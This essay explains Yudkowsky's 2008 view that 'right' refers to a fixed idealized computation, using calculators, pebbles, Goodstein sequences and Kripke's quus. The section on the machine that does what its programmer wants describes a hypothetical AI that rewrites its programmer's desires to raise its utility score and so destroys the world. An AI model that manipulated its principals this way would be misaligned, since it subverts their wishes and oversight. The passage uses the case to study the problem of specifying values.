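# Yudkowsky's "Abstracted Idealized Dynamics" and the Calculator Analogy for Moral Reference

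## The question about moral words and the two calculators

Metaethics is the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true, while ordinary ethics is about which acts are right. The metaethics page on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence, gives the question of what goodness consists of as an example of metaethics, and the question of whether one ought to steal from banks to help the deserving poor as an example of ordinary ethics.

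In the summer of 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, argued that the word "right" refers to a computation. He developed this metaethical position in a series of posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it picks out, as "Paris" picks out a city. A computation here is a procedure that fixes an answer for each input, regardless of which physical device carries it out or whether any device does. A schoolchild, an abacus and a phone can all carry out multiplication, for example, and two very large numbers have a definite product even if nobody ever calculates it.

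The position is an answer to a puzzle. Yudkowsky thinks that evolution produced our moral sense, that human brains do our moral thinking, and that nothing in physics labels an event good or bad. Rightness then seems to depend on human minds, so a change in those minds would seem to change what is right. Yet few people would accept that murder would become right if everybody came to like it. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid that conclusion without looking for moral facts somewhere beyond humanity.

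The archive at GreaterWrong, a second site that carries the posts, lists them in order. An essay on one-place and two-place words appeared on 27 June 2008. The comparison with arithmetic followed on 25 July in *Math is Subjunctively Objective*. Yudkowsky published his main statement, *The Meaning of Right*, on 29 July. Readers had trouble working out what it meant, so he tried to explain it on 8 August in *Morality as Fixed Computation*. *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics*, published on 12 August and marked as a follow-up to that post, is his second attempt to explain it.

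### The sum that neutrinos cannot change

The July post on mathematics is a dialogue with an unnamed sceptic. The sceptic grants that two sheep and three sheep make five sheep, and that pressing 2, + and 3 on a calculator displays 5, but questions whether it is a further fact that 2 + 3 = 5. The sceptic suggests that the equation may only describe what goes on in the speaker's head, where two imagined dots and three imagined dots make five.

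Yudkowsky replies with a thought experiment. A burst of neutrinos, particles that normally pass through matter without effect, happens to strike his neurons, so that when he pictures two dots joining three dots, he sees six. He would then say "2 + 3 = 6", but the sum would still be 5. If "2 + 3" meant whatever his brain produced, a stray particle could change arithmetic, but it can't, just as tampering with a calculator can't.

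The sceptic can fairly reply that Yudkowsky is judging the imagined case with his present, undamaged brain, so he gets five. If the neutrinos had struck, he would run the same test and conclude that 2 + 3 = 6 no matter what anyone thinks. The sum might then seem independent of what people think only because they have to imagine every case with the brains they have.

Yudkowsky accepts the description but denies that the conclusion follows. He agrees that after the accident he would say "6" and insist that this answer held regardless of opinion. He thinks both predictions are compatible with 2 + 3 equalling 5 before and after the accident. The sceptic has explained why Yudkowsky believes the sum is independent of belief, but explaining a belief is not evidence that it is false. Yudkowsky writes, "Not every question my brain asks is about my brain!" If neutrinos made a man called Autrey think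 that six sheep had come home, no sixth sheep would appear in the fold, which is what his question was about.

Yudkowsky also answers the objection that a brain's answer of 5 is poor evidence because the brain could have said 6. Suppose a psychiatrist finds defendants insane whenever the defence pays him, but gives an honest opinion when the judge pays. His opinion is still evidence when the judge pays, because it then depends on the defendant's actual condition. Similarly, a brain's answer to a sum is evidence when no neutrinos have hit the brain, because the answer then depends on what the sum actually is.

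None of this explains what an arithmetical fact is. When the sceptic asks where the fact is, if not in the brain, Yudkowsky answers "Damned if I know". He uses arithmetic as a case where most readers already agree that the answer doesn't depend on opinion, and is not reducing morality to something he already understands. Some commenters found arithmetic less mysterious than he did. One argued that the sum follows from the definitions of number and addition, so people in another world who believed 2 + 3 = 6 would not change the truth about *our* system of addition. This deflationary reading suits Yudkowsky's purpose just as well, because he needs only a fixed question whose answer doesn't change when a device that tries to answer it malfunctions.

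### A calculator that cannot be wrong

Near the end of the dialogue, Yudkowsky compares two kinds of calculator, and he develops the comparison in *Morality as Fixed Computation*. When someone presses 2, + and 3, a Type 1 calculator works on the question "What is 2 + 3?", while a Type 2 calculator works on "What do I output for 2 + 3?"

If *o* is the number on the screen, the Type 1 calculator is correct when *o* = 2 + 3, which is true only if it displays 5. The Type 2 calculator is correct when *o* = *o*, which is true whether it displays 5, 6 or a million. Any answer the Type 2 calculator displays is right because it displays it, so it can never make a mistake, and nobody could learn any arithmetic from it for the same reason.

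Both machines might normally show 5, and a person looking at the screens could not tell them apart. But if a stray particle changes both displays to 6, the Type 1 machine's answer is now wrong, while the Type 2 machine's is still right, because the correct answer for that machine changes with its display.

Anyone who thinks that a change in our minds would change what is right is treating people as Type 2 machines, whose moral question is "What will I decide to do?" Yudkowsky thinks we resemble the other kind. He says our moral question is about how to keep our friends from getting hurt, how everyone can have more fun, and around a thousand other things. His evidence is what deliberation is like from the inside, which is informal but has some force. If a woman is wondering whether to break a promise, it doesn't help to assure her that whatever she does will turn out to have been right, because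 she is trying to find something out and the Type 2 reading leaves her nothing to discover.

### Rightness without a slot for the judge

*The Meaning of Right* makes the same point in terms of functions, using the word "sexy" as an example. One can treat the word as a two-place function, which takes an admirer and a person admired and gives different results for different admirers. Or one can fix a single standard of taste, which Yudkowsky labels Sexiness_20934, and get a one-place function that takes only the person admired.

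Let R(*p*, *s*) be the verdict on situation *s* by person *p*'s standards. Fixing the standards gives a function r(*s*) that no longer takes a person as an input. Yudkowsky claims that when he says "right" he means r.

He names a few parts of r (did everyone survive, are people happy, do they control their own lives, has justice been served) but says that the full list is too long to write down and unknown to the person who uses it. The list also includes the moral arguments that would change the person's mind if the person heard them. Present opinions therefore only approximate r and can be wrong about it. In contrast, he describes a toy planning machine that saves children. Its whole function is to test whether an action leads to the child's living. If jumping in the air would save the child, then it is a fact that jumping passes the test, even if the machine saves the child by stamping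 its left foot instead.

Suppose someone slips Yudkowsky a pill that makes him want to kill people. On the two-place reading, the function takes as inputs the situation and the standards of the man in it. Since the pill makes him favour killing, the function now outputs that killing is right. On the one-place reading, the function takes only the situation, including whether anyone was killed, so the pill doesn't change its output and killing is still just as wrong. Yudkowsky grants that he might kill after taking the pill, but says that in that case "something other than morality would be controlling my actions".

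One commenter complained that the post begins by *treating* morality as a one-place function and a little later says that it *is* one, with no argument in between. The complaint is fair, because the verdict on the pill follows from the one-place reading and so cannot also prove it. The verdict does match the way people already talk. Most speakers refuse to say that a drug could make murder right, which the one-place reading predicts and the two-place reading does not. A philosopher who thinks that ordinary speech is confused on this point will want a further argument.

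In this account, facts about a speaker's brain bear on which function the speaker's word refers to, and the brain also runs that function, slowly and with errors. But the function and the situation together settle the verdict, whatever else is true of the judge's brain. Rightness is therefore, in Yudkowsky's words, "not tied to the state of anyone's brain, including your own brain".

Yudkowsky's best illustration is about arithmetic rather than morality. He imagines a mind that automatically tags every group of objects with its remainder after division by five, though its owner has never heard of division. Seventeen pebbles would look "2-ish" to the owner, who would be mistaken to think that the pebbles themselves carry the tag. But 17 does leave a remainder of 2, and it still would if a blow to the head made 17 pebbles look 3-ish.

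*Math is Subjunctively Objective* qualifies the slogan about brains by noting that some moral questions take minds as *input*. It is okay to kiss someone only if that person wants a kiss. Happiness, which is on Yudkowsky's list, is a state of mind. A drug that made a friend loathe chocolate would change which present was kind. The view excludes only the approval of whoever is judging as an input. The chocolate drug matters because it changes someone affected by the judge's choice, whereas the killing pill changes the judge.

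The sceptic's point about neutrinos has a moral version, which Yudkowsky took up on 26 July, the day after the dialogue. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Does Your Morality Care What You Think?*, reposted a summary of it. If evolution or education had convinced you that some practice you now condemn was moral, you would say it was moral no matter what anyone thought. By the reasoning of the arithmetic case, that would not matter much, since an altered judge's confidence has no bearing on the question the unaltered judge was asking.

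A commenter on *The Meaning of Right* pointed out a difference between the two cases. Suppose magic rewrote everyone's brain overnight, along with all the records. The old moral function would still exist in the abstract, but nobody could consult it. If everyone's arithmetic were rewritten instead, people would soon notice because their bridges would fall down. This objection is about knowledge and doesn't refute the claim about truth. It does mean that a corrupted moral judge lacks the outside check that a corrupted calculator has.

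### Ord's summary and the reply to it

In a comment on the same post, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, asked whether it could be summarized in one sentence: "I should X" means that I would attempt to X if I were fully informed. By "fully informed" he meant having all the relevant facts and all the best philosophical arguments. He added a longer version to cover judgments about other people. In that version, a woman who judges that a man should do something is judging that she would want him to do it if she were fully informed.

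Ord listed three advantages of the summary. It allowed that people could be mistaken about what they should do, since they might lack a fact or an argument. It gave moral persuasion a purpose. It also reduced the puzzling word "should" to the simpler word "want". He saw a drawback in that two fully informed judges could reach opposite verdicts on the same act and both be correct. Ord was interpreting Yudkowsky, not stating his own view, and he later said he thought the position false.

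Yudkowsky rejected it and explained why in *Morality as Fixed Computation*. There he says that "I should X" means that X answers one long question, which starts with "What will save my people?" and goes on to fun, control over our own lives, good jokes and much else. "I should X" does not mean that the speaker would attempt X under some set of conditions, however good those conditions are.

The two formulas mostly give the same answer, because a well-informed person with decent values would usually attempt the act that answers the question. They give different answers if the pill installs a desire to kill that no fact or argument can remove. A man who swallowed it would attempt to kill even when fully informed, so by Ord's formula he should. The formula allows for the agent's ignorance, but it is still a Type 2 question, because it makes the right act depend on what the agent would do with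 better information.

Ord's formula could be repaired to handle this case by having "I" always refer to the speaker as he actually is, before any pill, even when he describes situations in which he has taken one. (Philosophers call a term that refers to the same thing in every situation we describe a rigid designator.) The repaired formula also condemns the killing. The two accounts would still differ over what makes an act right. On the repaired formula, an act is right because the informed speaker would attempt it. For Yudkowsky, it is right because it answers the question, and if information draws the speaker towards it, that is because information helps with answering questions.

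### The machine that does what its programmer wants

Yudkowsky showed what goes wrong with a Type 2 question using an example from his work at the time. He was trying to work out how to build what he called Friendly AI, a powerful artificial intelligence that would reliably do good. Suppose a programmer tries to give an AI the principle "Do what I want" and nearly succeeds. The AI has a utility function, a rule that gives each possible state of the world a score, and it acts to make the score as high as it can. Yudkowsky gives four of the scores.

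| The programmer's desire | 20 units of X exist | 30 units of Y exist |
|---|---|---|
| Weak desire for X | 20 | 0 |
| Strong desire for Y | 0 | 60 |

The numbers fit a rule that gives one point for each unit of something the programmer weakly desires, two for each unit of something strongly desired, and none for anything not desired.

At the start, the programmer has a weak desire for X, which is hard to obtain. The AI can score at most 20 without changing the programmer. Making 30 units of Y scores nothing by itself, because the programmer does not want Y. Changing the programmer's mind and then supplying X also scores nothing. But if the AI instils a strong desire for Y and makes 30 units of it, the score is 60, so it changes the programmer. Y can be anything easy to make in bulk, and Yudkowsky suggests iron atoms, which are very stable. The scoring does not limit the AI to 30 units, and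 he remarks that this design "destroys the world".

The AI has followed its instructions, which were to bring about a state in which the programmer wants something and has it. Like the Type 2 calculator, it works on a question whose correct answer it is free to change.

Yudkowsky considers some repairs to the design but concludes that nobody can patch it. The designers might tell the AI to ignore how strongly the programmer wants things, so that any satisfied desire scores one point. The AI would still prefer desires it can satisfy with near certainty. If it had a 90 per cent chance of delivering X and a 99.9 per cent chance of delivering Y, it would expect 0.9 points from X and 0.999 from Y, so it would make the programmer want Y. A ban on modifying the programmer would be too broad, since even talking to someone modifies them. A ban on particular kinds of modification would give the AI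 a reason to look for kinds the ban missed.

Some of his readers disagreed. One proposed holding the programmer's desires constant and letting the score vary only with what exists. Another, in a much later comment, proposed defining human values by how things were before the AI started running, but said this looked very much like a patch. Both proposals seem to fix the flaw in the table. If the desires are held fixed, only the top row counts, so X scores 20, Y scores 0, and the AI gains nothing by tampering with anyone.

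But the repair turns the programmer's desire from a variable into a constant, just as the one-place function does with the person judging. The readers who found the patch had in effect swapped a Type 2 question for a Type 1 question, though not a good one. An AI that served the programmer's initial desires would go on delivering X after the programmer had learned that X was poisonous. Yudkowsky's fixed question is supposed to leave room for such learning, and even for moral arguments that change what a person counts as a moral argument, provided the changes develop from the same starting point.

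He ends up with an odd picture of the designer's predicament. A Type 1 calculator wants to build an AI that will answer its question, but it cannot read its own transistors and so cannot print the question out. It has to get the AI to examine the calculator and find the question there. Rewarding the AI for any answer that matches what the calculator asks for would be a cheap substitute, and it would produce a Type 2 machine again. How an AI could do the job properly was something Yudkowsky said he was still working out. (His proposal went by the name of coherent extrapolated volition.)

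Another commenter doubted the premise that people refuse to have their desires adjusted to be easier to satisfy, arguing that ascetics train themselves to want less and that nobody would turn down a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. A fellow commenter replied that such people change their tastes to serve their terminal values, the things they value for their own sake, without changing those values. That seems right for the vegetable juice, but less obviously right for a monk. In either case, the person judges the new desire by his existing standards and may reject it, whereas the AI in the table would count any strong, easily satisfied new desire as an improvement.

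Ord was not satisfied, and replied that he could not see where the particular question was supposed to come from. By 10 August, Yudkowsky had begun to doubt his choice of words, and in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* he suggested that readers replace "computation" with "idealized abstract dynamic". Two days later he used a version of that phrase as the title of *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics*. In that post he also changed the calculator example from adding 2 and 3, as in the earlier posts, to multiplying 19 by 103, a product that few readers know before they work it out.

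## What it means to call morality an abstracted idealized dynamic

In the post of 12 August, Yudkowsky suspected that the word "computation" made some readers think of something complicated and boring, like Microsoft Word. The phrase "abstracted idealized dynamic" is clumsier but easier to explain one word at a time. A dynamic is a process that unfolds step by step. Abstracting it means considering it apart from any machine or brain that carries it out, and idealizing it means setting aside the mistakes those machines and brains make.

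Yudkowsky finds a counterpart in arithmetic for each of several ordinary beliefs about morality: that you can discover a moral truth just by thinking, that two people thinking separately may arrive at the same one, that you can be wrong, that the right act can depend on the facts, and that people disagree. He says explicitly that this doesn't prove morality is multiplication, since two things can share a property without being the same thing. The parallels show only that a truth need not be mysterious just because nobody has thought of it yet and no physical object contains it. Some truths about multiplication fit that description and aren't mysterious.

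One commenter called the thesis vacuous, arguing that everything minds do is computation. That objection would be fair if Yudkowsky were claiming only that brains compute when they think about morality, but his claim is about what the word "right" refers to. If "right" meant "commanded by God", brains would still compute when they thought about God's commands, but the word would refer to the commands.

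### Answers nobody has worked out yet

A man sees a slave being whipped, and it doesn't occur to him that slavery is wrong. He goes home, imagines himself in the slave's place, and concludes that it is. Yudkowsky compares him to someone who counts the sides of a rectangle of pebbles, 19 by 103, then goes home, draws the blinds, and calculates that it holds 1,957 pebbles. At home, both men work out their answers from what they already knew about the outside world.

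The pebble counter can write out his steps for anyone to check, but the other man can report only that he put himself in the slave's place and that slavery then seemed wrong. One commenter, citing the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, objected that people mostly reach moral conclusions by intuition and find the reasons afterwards, so nobody performs the supposed computation. Another replied that brains constantly do mathematics that people can't describe. That seems right, and catching a ball is an example. But a man who can't inspect his steps also can't check them directly for mistakes.

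A person can see every step of a procedure and still have no idea what result it will produce. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a table of rules. With six states and two symbols, the table has only twelve entries. Yudkowsky mentions a machine of this size that writes about 4.6 × 10¹⁴³⁹ ones and stops after about 2.5 × 10²⁸⁷⁹ steps.

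Those figures were the record when he wrote. The timeline in Busy Beaver Challenge's *BB(6)*, a page kept by an online research group, dates the machine to December 2007 and shows that its record was broken in 2010. In June 2025 a contributor known as mxdys found a six-state machine whose running time exceeds a tower of eleven million 10s, each the exponent of the one below. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that the same person broke the record again nine days later. A machine called Antihydra may illustrate Yudkowsky's point better, because researchers have its complete table and still can't prove whether it ever stops.

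### Why no calculator can be the standard

Yudkowsky believes that people who start out unsure about a moral question and think about it independently reach the same conclusion more often than chance would allow, although we remember the heated disagreements. He gives no figures. His example in *The Meaning of Right* is that if three people find a pie and argue about how to divide it, the idea of taking a third each is bound to occur to all of them.

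We know why calculators' answers match. If two calculators have the same circuit diagram, we can predict that they will show the same number without knowing the number or seeing the diagram. A hundred calculators that multiply in different ways should also match, as should a count of the pebbles, because they all give the answer to the same question. Yudkowsky infers that people whose moral conclusions match are probably working on similar questions.

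Now suppose a cosmic ray hits a transistor in calculator Q, so that Q shows 1959 while calculator X shows 1957. Q is obviously wrong, but explaining why it is *wrong* and not merely different from X is harder. Nine more calculators showing 1957 would not be enough, because 1957 might be a "mere fad among calculators". Yudkowsky answers that 1957 is the number to predict for everything else that performs this multiplication, including calculators nobody has switched on and pebbles nobody has counted.

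Yudkowsky speaks of an idealized answer because no physical device can be the standard of correctness. Suppose that each of a hundred calculators has a 10 per cent chance of error, and we make one of them the standard. It would still make errors, but it would now be a Type 2 calculator, so nobody could call its answer a mistake. The same is true of arithmetic in one's own head.

This creates a puzzle for anyone who thinks, as Yudkowsky does, that the world consists of particles following physical laws. Electrons don't make mistakes, individually or together, and the damaged calculator was still following those laws. He locates the error in the relation between the machine and somebody's model of it. Someone believed the calculator would multiply 19 by 103, and the cosmic ray made that belief false. Calling the display incorrect means that the calculator "physically departed from the idealized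 question that I had in mind". One could equally say that 1959 is the answer to a different question, the one that the damaged circuits now compute.

The explanation suits calculators because people build them to multiply. As another commenter noted, nobody built human beings to answer moral questions, and natural selection "designed" them only to make more copies of their genes. A moral error therefore has to be a departure from the question the thinker has in mind, not from a designer's purpose, and the thinker can't write that question down.

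### Pebbles under a blindfold

The man in the armchair had already counted both sides of his rectangle. Yudkowsky next imagines a long line of pebbles and asks how many there would be in six such lines. You start to count, and at 8 somebody blindfolds you. You already know that the answer is even and greater than 48. (It is also a multiple of six, and at least 54 because there were pebbles left to count.) To learn more, you would have to look at the line. The question is what result a rule would produce if somebody applied it to that real line, even though the six-line rectangle doesn't exist.

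Many moral questions have this form. A woman has to disarm a bomb and doesn't know whether to cut the red wire or the green one. She can say that she should cut whichever wire disarms it. The green wire is the one to cut because a certain rule, applied to the true state of the bomb, gives "cut the green wire", not because of a label on the wire. In terms of r(*s*), she may know the function r well enough but not the situation *s*, whereas the man who saw the whipping had *s* in front of him but had not yet worked out r.

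If she has good evidence that cutting the green wire will disarm the bomb, cuts it, and the bomb explodes, she still did what she should have done in one sense. Yudkowsky's example concerns the other sense, in which what she should do depends on the actual wiring. He could capture the first sense by giving the rule her evidence as input instead of the facts.

His extreme case of applying a rule to something physical is a Goodstein sequence, named after the mathematician Reuben Goodstein. Take a whole number and write it as a sum of powers of 2. Change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in powers of 3, change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1 again, and carry on, raising the base each time, until you reach 0. (Exponents get the same treatment, so 2² becomes 3³.) Starting from 3, it goes like this:

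| Base | Number in that base | With the base raised | After subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 = 2 + 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 = one 3 | one 4 = 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3, with no 4s in it | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109 and keeps climbing for so long that the number of terms before it reaches 0 has more than 121 million digits. The line in Yudkowsky's example has at least 9 pebbles, so the universe doesn't contain enough matter to lay out its sequence.

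Goodstein proved in 1944 that all these sequences reach 0. The proof replaces the base in every term with an infinite number. Raising the base then changes nothing, subtracting 1 makes the term smaller, and infinite numbers of this kind (called ordinals) can't keep getting smaller forever. Yudkowsky's example therefore needs a small correction, because he treats stopping as a property of the unseen line's sequence, when the sequence stops whatever the length of the line. The length does affect how long the sequence takes to stop, from six terms for three pebbles to that enormous number for four. With this correction the example works, because the line of pebbles has a definite number of terms that goes with it, though nobody has counted the pebbles and no physical process will ever run through the terms.

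A reader asked how Yudkowsky, who was sceptical about infinite sets, could be comfortable with this, given that neither an infinite set nor the full sequence can exist in the physical universe. Unlike an infinite set, a Goodstein sequence is finite, and so is every number in it. But the usual proof that it ends relies on infinite numbers, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that the standard axioms for whole numbers can't prove that every Goodstein sequence ends. For any single line of pebbles, those axioms are enough in principle, since a proof could write out the whole sequence.

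### Bob, Sally and Enamuh

To explain moral disagreement, Yudkowsky invents a dispute over Enamuh, which is "humane" spelled backwards. Bob says that Enamuh outputs "Cut the blue wire", and Sally says it outputs "Cut the brown wire". One of them may have made a mistake in applying the rules, as people do when they multiply, or may be wrong about how the bomb is wired. In either case, there is a single answer that both are trying to find.

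Bob and Sally may also be mistakenly using the same word for two different processes. If the processes differ only in the sixth decimal place and both pick the same wire, Bob and Sally can reasonably treat them as one. Several of these explanations can hold at once. For example, Bob may have misread the wiring and mean something slightly different by the word.

Yudkowsky adds that some further process, Meta-Enamuh, might determine what Enamuh is, and Bob or Sally might be wrong about *that*. Two tax inspectors can disagree in this way when one has misread the statute that sets the rule they both apply. Yudkowsky doesn't think morality depends on anything like a separate statute. Morality includes a specification of how it itself changes, so it is "not a guess at the product of some different and outside source". The man who came to reject slavery used one part of his moral outlook, his sympathy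 for someone in pain, to overturn another part, his acceptance of the custom.

The post gives no way to tell a miscalculation from a difference in subject. In the comments, the philosopher Richard Chappell asked which facts about Bob and Sally would decide between the two.

### Moore's open question

Anyone who claims that "right" refers to a computation has to answer an older argument. The British philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that nobody can define "good" as some other property, such as being pleasant, because one can always ask whether pleasant things are good. By contrast, someone who understands the word "bachelor" can't seriously wonder whether bachelors are unmarried. Moore concluded that goodness is not pleasantness or any other natural property.

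Yudkowsky answers him in *The Meaning of Right*, starting from the question "Why is it good to be happy?" If you replace "good" with what it stands for, you are asking why happiness matches a list that includes happiness, survival, justice and individuality. The mind computes this so quickly that there hardly seems to be anything to explain, as if you had asked why 4 = 4. The bomb and whipping cases are more like 2 + 2 = 4, because the person has something to work out.

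The comparison is a little loose, since happiness is only one item on the list. Asking why happiness is good is closer to asking why a list that begins with 4 has a 4 in it. This helps Yudkowsky respond to Moore. On his account, it should remain an open question whether *everything* that makes people happy is good, because for any part of rightness one can imagine another part overriding it. He judges, for example, that it would not be right to drag a child off the railway tracks if that left everyone on Earth unable to love. Yudkowsky thinks goodness is just all the parts taken together, though people are tempted to infer some further thing behind them because each short definition fails.

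One can still ask whether the whole function is right. Yudkowsky says that "that big function" and "right" are two labels for one computation, so the claim that the function is right would read A = A if anyone could write out both sides in full. Nobody can, so the question feels open. Philosophers often make the same point about water, since people could sensibly wonder whether it was H₂O even though it always was. This reply undermines Moore's argument, but it gives no positive reason to believe that "right" refers to such a function, and it assumes that speakers have the same function in mind.

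### A hundred calculators from one factory

Yudkowsky grants that a hundred calculators can be extremely strong evidence about a product even if each is only 90 per cent reliable. He is right if their errors are independent, because the chance that fifty or more are wrong is then about 6 in 10²⁴. Even those fifty would have to give the same wrong answer to mislead anyone.

Suppose instead that all hundred calculators contain the same chip, which has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty. They will always agree, but they will all be wrong one time in ten, so a hundred are no more reliable than one. Much weaker dependence also reduces the benefit of using many calculators. If the errors of any two have a correlation of just 0.1, the share of the hundred that errs is as unpredictable as it would be among about nine independent calculators.

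Human moral judgments look more like the outputs of the calculators with the shared chip. People inherit similar brains and learn their morals from parents and neighbours who learned from one another. A commenter on *The Meaning of Right* worried that the modern world might have twisted everyone's moral sense in the same direction, in which case a person's friends and respected peers would share the error and not point it out. Slavery, Yudkowsky's usual example of moral change, supports this worry. He describes it as something our ancestors got wrong, but in many ancient cities a poll of a hundred free citizens would have shown firm support for it. Agreement between cultures that had little contact would be better evidence, though their members would still have similar brains.

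Another comment there, apparently by Robin Hanson, asked whether people are "built to actually agree given enough analysis and discussion" or only to expect agreement mistakenly. We expect calculators to match because we know something about their circuits. A person's confidence that others would agree after enough discussion may be only a feeling that accompanies moral judgment. If a calculator printed "all other calculators agree" under every result, that would be no reason to trust it more. Yudkowsky's own reason for expecting agreement is that nearly all humans share the same basic psychology. This is at least a claim about how people are built, but he offers it as grounds for hope, and it would need a good deal of evidence to support a prediction.

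One reader said that the August post had finally made sense of "computation", but saw a difference between arithmetic and morality. If makers built 90 per cent of calculators to add ten to every result, those calculators would give 19 × 103 as 1967, and anyone could expose the error by laying out pebbles and counting them. The reader said that morality has nothing like the pebbles to check the calculators against.

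Part of a reply comes from the August post, which treats a rectangle of pebbles as one more physical thing that embodies the multiplication. Whoever counts the pebbles may lose their place, but the rectangle exposes the bad calculators because it is unlikely to share their fault. A Goodstein sequence that starts from nine pebbles has a definite length, even though it is too long to lay out in pebbles. So the lack of a physical check doesn't show that moral questions have no answers. But mathematicians trust their proofs about such long sequences partly because the same methods give results that anyone can confirm in small cases, such as the sequence that starts from 3. It is hard to think of a moral case that everyone could check as easily.

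*The Meaning of Right* gives a more radical reply to the reader's fear that all our moral calculators might fail to match reality. Yudkowsky doesn't believe in a source of morality outside humanity, so there was never anything for moral pebbles to measure. If "add ten" had been part of every human's moral sense from the start, and no argument could dislodge it, then adding ten would be part of what "right" means. People can still check one part of their morality against another. Yudkowsky imagines someone who is disgusted by interracial marriage and calls the disgust a moral intuition. He answers that there is no general rule to obey intuitions, and that such a marriage doesn't hurt anyone if both partners consent.

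This reply lets him say that our ancestors were wrong about slavery, if they would have rejected it after hearing the arguments that had force by their own standards. It also gives up part of the comparison with arithmetic. People could discover that every calculator in the world was off by ten, but on this account nothing would count as discovering a similar error in human morality. Someone also still has to work out which features of our moral thinking belong to the function and which are faults in how we run it, and consulting more minds built like ours can't settle that.

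## Which computation does a speaker's word "right" pick out?

In the comments on the August post, Richard Chappell argued that even complete physical knowledge of a brain would not settle which features of our moral thinking belong to the function and which are faults. A brain's physical states fit many different computations, and which one it "really" performs depends on what an observer abstracts away as irrelevant or idealizes away as error. Chappell therefore doubted that anything could settle whether Bob has miscalculated or has correctly answered a different question from Sally's. He saw one way out, which was to accept that some idealizations are simply the right ones and nothing explains why. But Yudkowsky wanted a theory without such unexplained facts.

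Philosophers of computing have given some support to the premise about many computations. On an account that Paul Schweizer describes as the natural standard, a physical system performs a computation if someone can match its physical states to the computation's states so that the changes correspond. Such matches are easy to find. Suppose an electronic gate puts out a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. An engineer who reads high as 1 and low as 0 will call it an AND gate, because it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. An engineer who reads high as 0 and low as 1 will call it an OR gate, because it gives 1 when at least one input is 1. The physicist Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, concludes that what we believe computers do is our convention, and that other conventions would be equally valid.

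Relabelling of this sort is only a minor problem for Yudkowsky's account. The two engineers expect the same voltages, and however we label the states inside a woman's brain, she looks at the same bomb and cuts the same wire. Idealization is a bigger problem, because it determines which of a device's outputs count as mistakes. An eight-digit pocket calculator shows an error sign for 10,000 × 10,000. We say that it multiplies but has run out of digits. We could also say that it correctly computes another function, which equals the product up to 99,999,999 and an error sign after that. Both descriptions fit the circuits, and we prefer the first because we know what people want calculators for.

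A commenter, Psy-Kosh, replied to Chappell that "should" refers to whatever underlying computation a person's brain runs when they try to work out what to do. Psy-Kosh asked how people could mean anything by the word if they didn't mean that. Chappell answered that this still left the question open, because someone has to say which computation the brain is running.

Another reader doubted that the brain has separate machinery for morality. A program that counts up by ones will print 2, 3, 5 and 7 along with the other numbers, but no part of it tests for primes. Moral judgments might likewise be some of the outputs of a general system for forming preferences, and we might single them out afterwards because they don't depend on the agent's own standards. If that is how brains work, pointing at the machinery won't isolate the function r.

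Somebody else observed that the physical facts always underdetermine our models, yet bridges still stand. But an engineer lacks evidence about a bridge that has a definite strength, whereas Chappell claimed that even complete evidence would not pick out one computation. The bridge example does suggest a better answer to Chappell. Two models of a bridge can differ and still both predict that it will carry a lorry. Similarly, if every sensible idealization of Bob's brain implied that slavery is wrong, it would hardly matter that there were several of them.

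### Quus and the melting wire

Saul Kripke, an American philosopher, raised a general problem of this kind in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, the person says 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" the person has always meant *quus*, a function with this definition:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

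Every sum the person has done fits both functions. The answer consistent with their past usage is 125 if they meant plus and 5 if they meant quus. The sceptic asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus.

Saying that the person was following a rule about counting doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. A more promising answer is that the person was always disposed to say 125. Kripke objects that people have no such dispositions for numbers too long to take in, and that some people are disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry. If what people meant by "plus" depended only on what they were disposed to say, those people would be correctly computing some other function, which is also the problem with the Type 2 calculator.

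Kripke also considers the idea that a machine might embody the function a person means. He points out that real machines are finite and break down, as when a wire melts or a gear slips. But if the designer wanted the wire to melt at that moment, the machine would be working perfectly. Whether it has malfunctioned depends on the program its designer had in mind, which we can't learn by inspecting the machine alone.

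In Yudkowsky's explanation of the cosmic-ray error, the user's question likewise sets the standard for the calculator's answer. The explanation works only if that question is definite, and it is hard to say who or what asks such a question of a human being. Natural selection doesn't, for the reason already given. If the speaker's intention sets the standard instead, we still have to answer Kripke's sceptic, who asks what makes it an intention to add. Kripke suggested, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that we say people mean addition when their answers agree well enough with the community's. Yudkowsky can't easily accept this, since he refused to let a majority of calculators decide what 19 × 103 is.

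Yudkowsky could fairly reply that Kripke's problem affects every word, and that if "plus" refers to addition despite it, "right" may refer to a particular computation too. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1983 that when several meanings fit our usage, the more natural one has a better claim to be what we mean. Addition is a more natural function than quus, so this is a reasonable defence of arithmetic, but it helps less with a function that Yudkowsky thinks is too long to write down. If two such functions differ only in how much weight they give to justice, neither looks more natural than the other. These rivals also aren't contrived like quus, because people really do weigh justice differently.

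### Ord asks for an exact statement

Toby Ord wrote in the same thread that Yudkowsky had made many telling points, but he doubted that readers understood the theory well enough to apply it to new cases. He asked for a short post built around an "if and only if" statement linking a person's judgment about what somebody should do to facts about the natural world.

Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't sure what Ord was asking for. He found mainstream philosophy too vague for AI work, and he distrusted ideas made to look mathematical. Ord explained that he had meant structured English rather than symbols, and as an example he repeated his one-sentence summary about what a fully informed judge would want.

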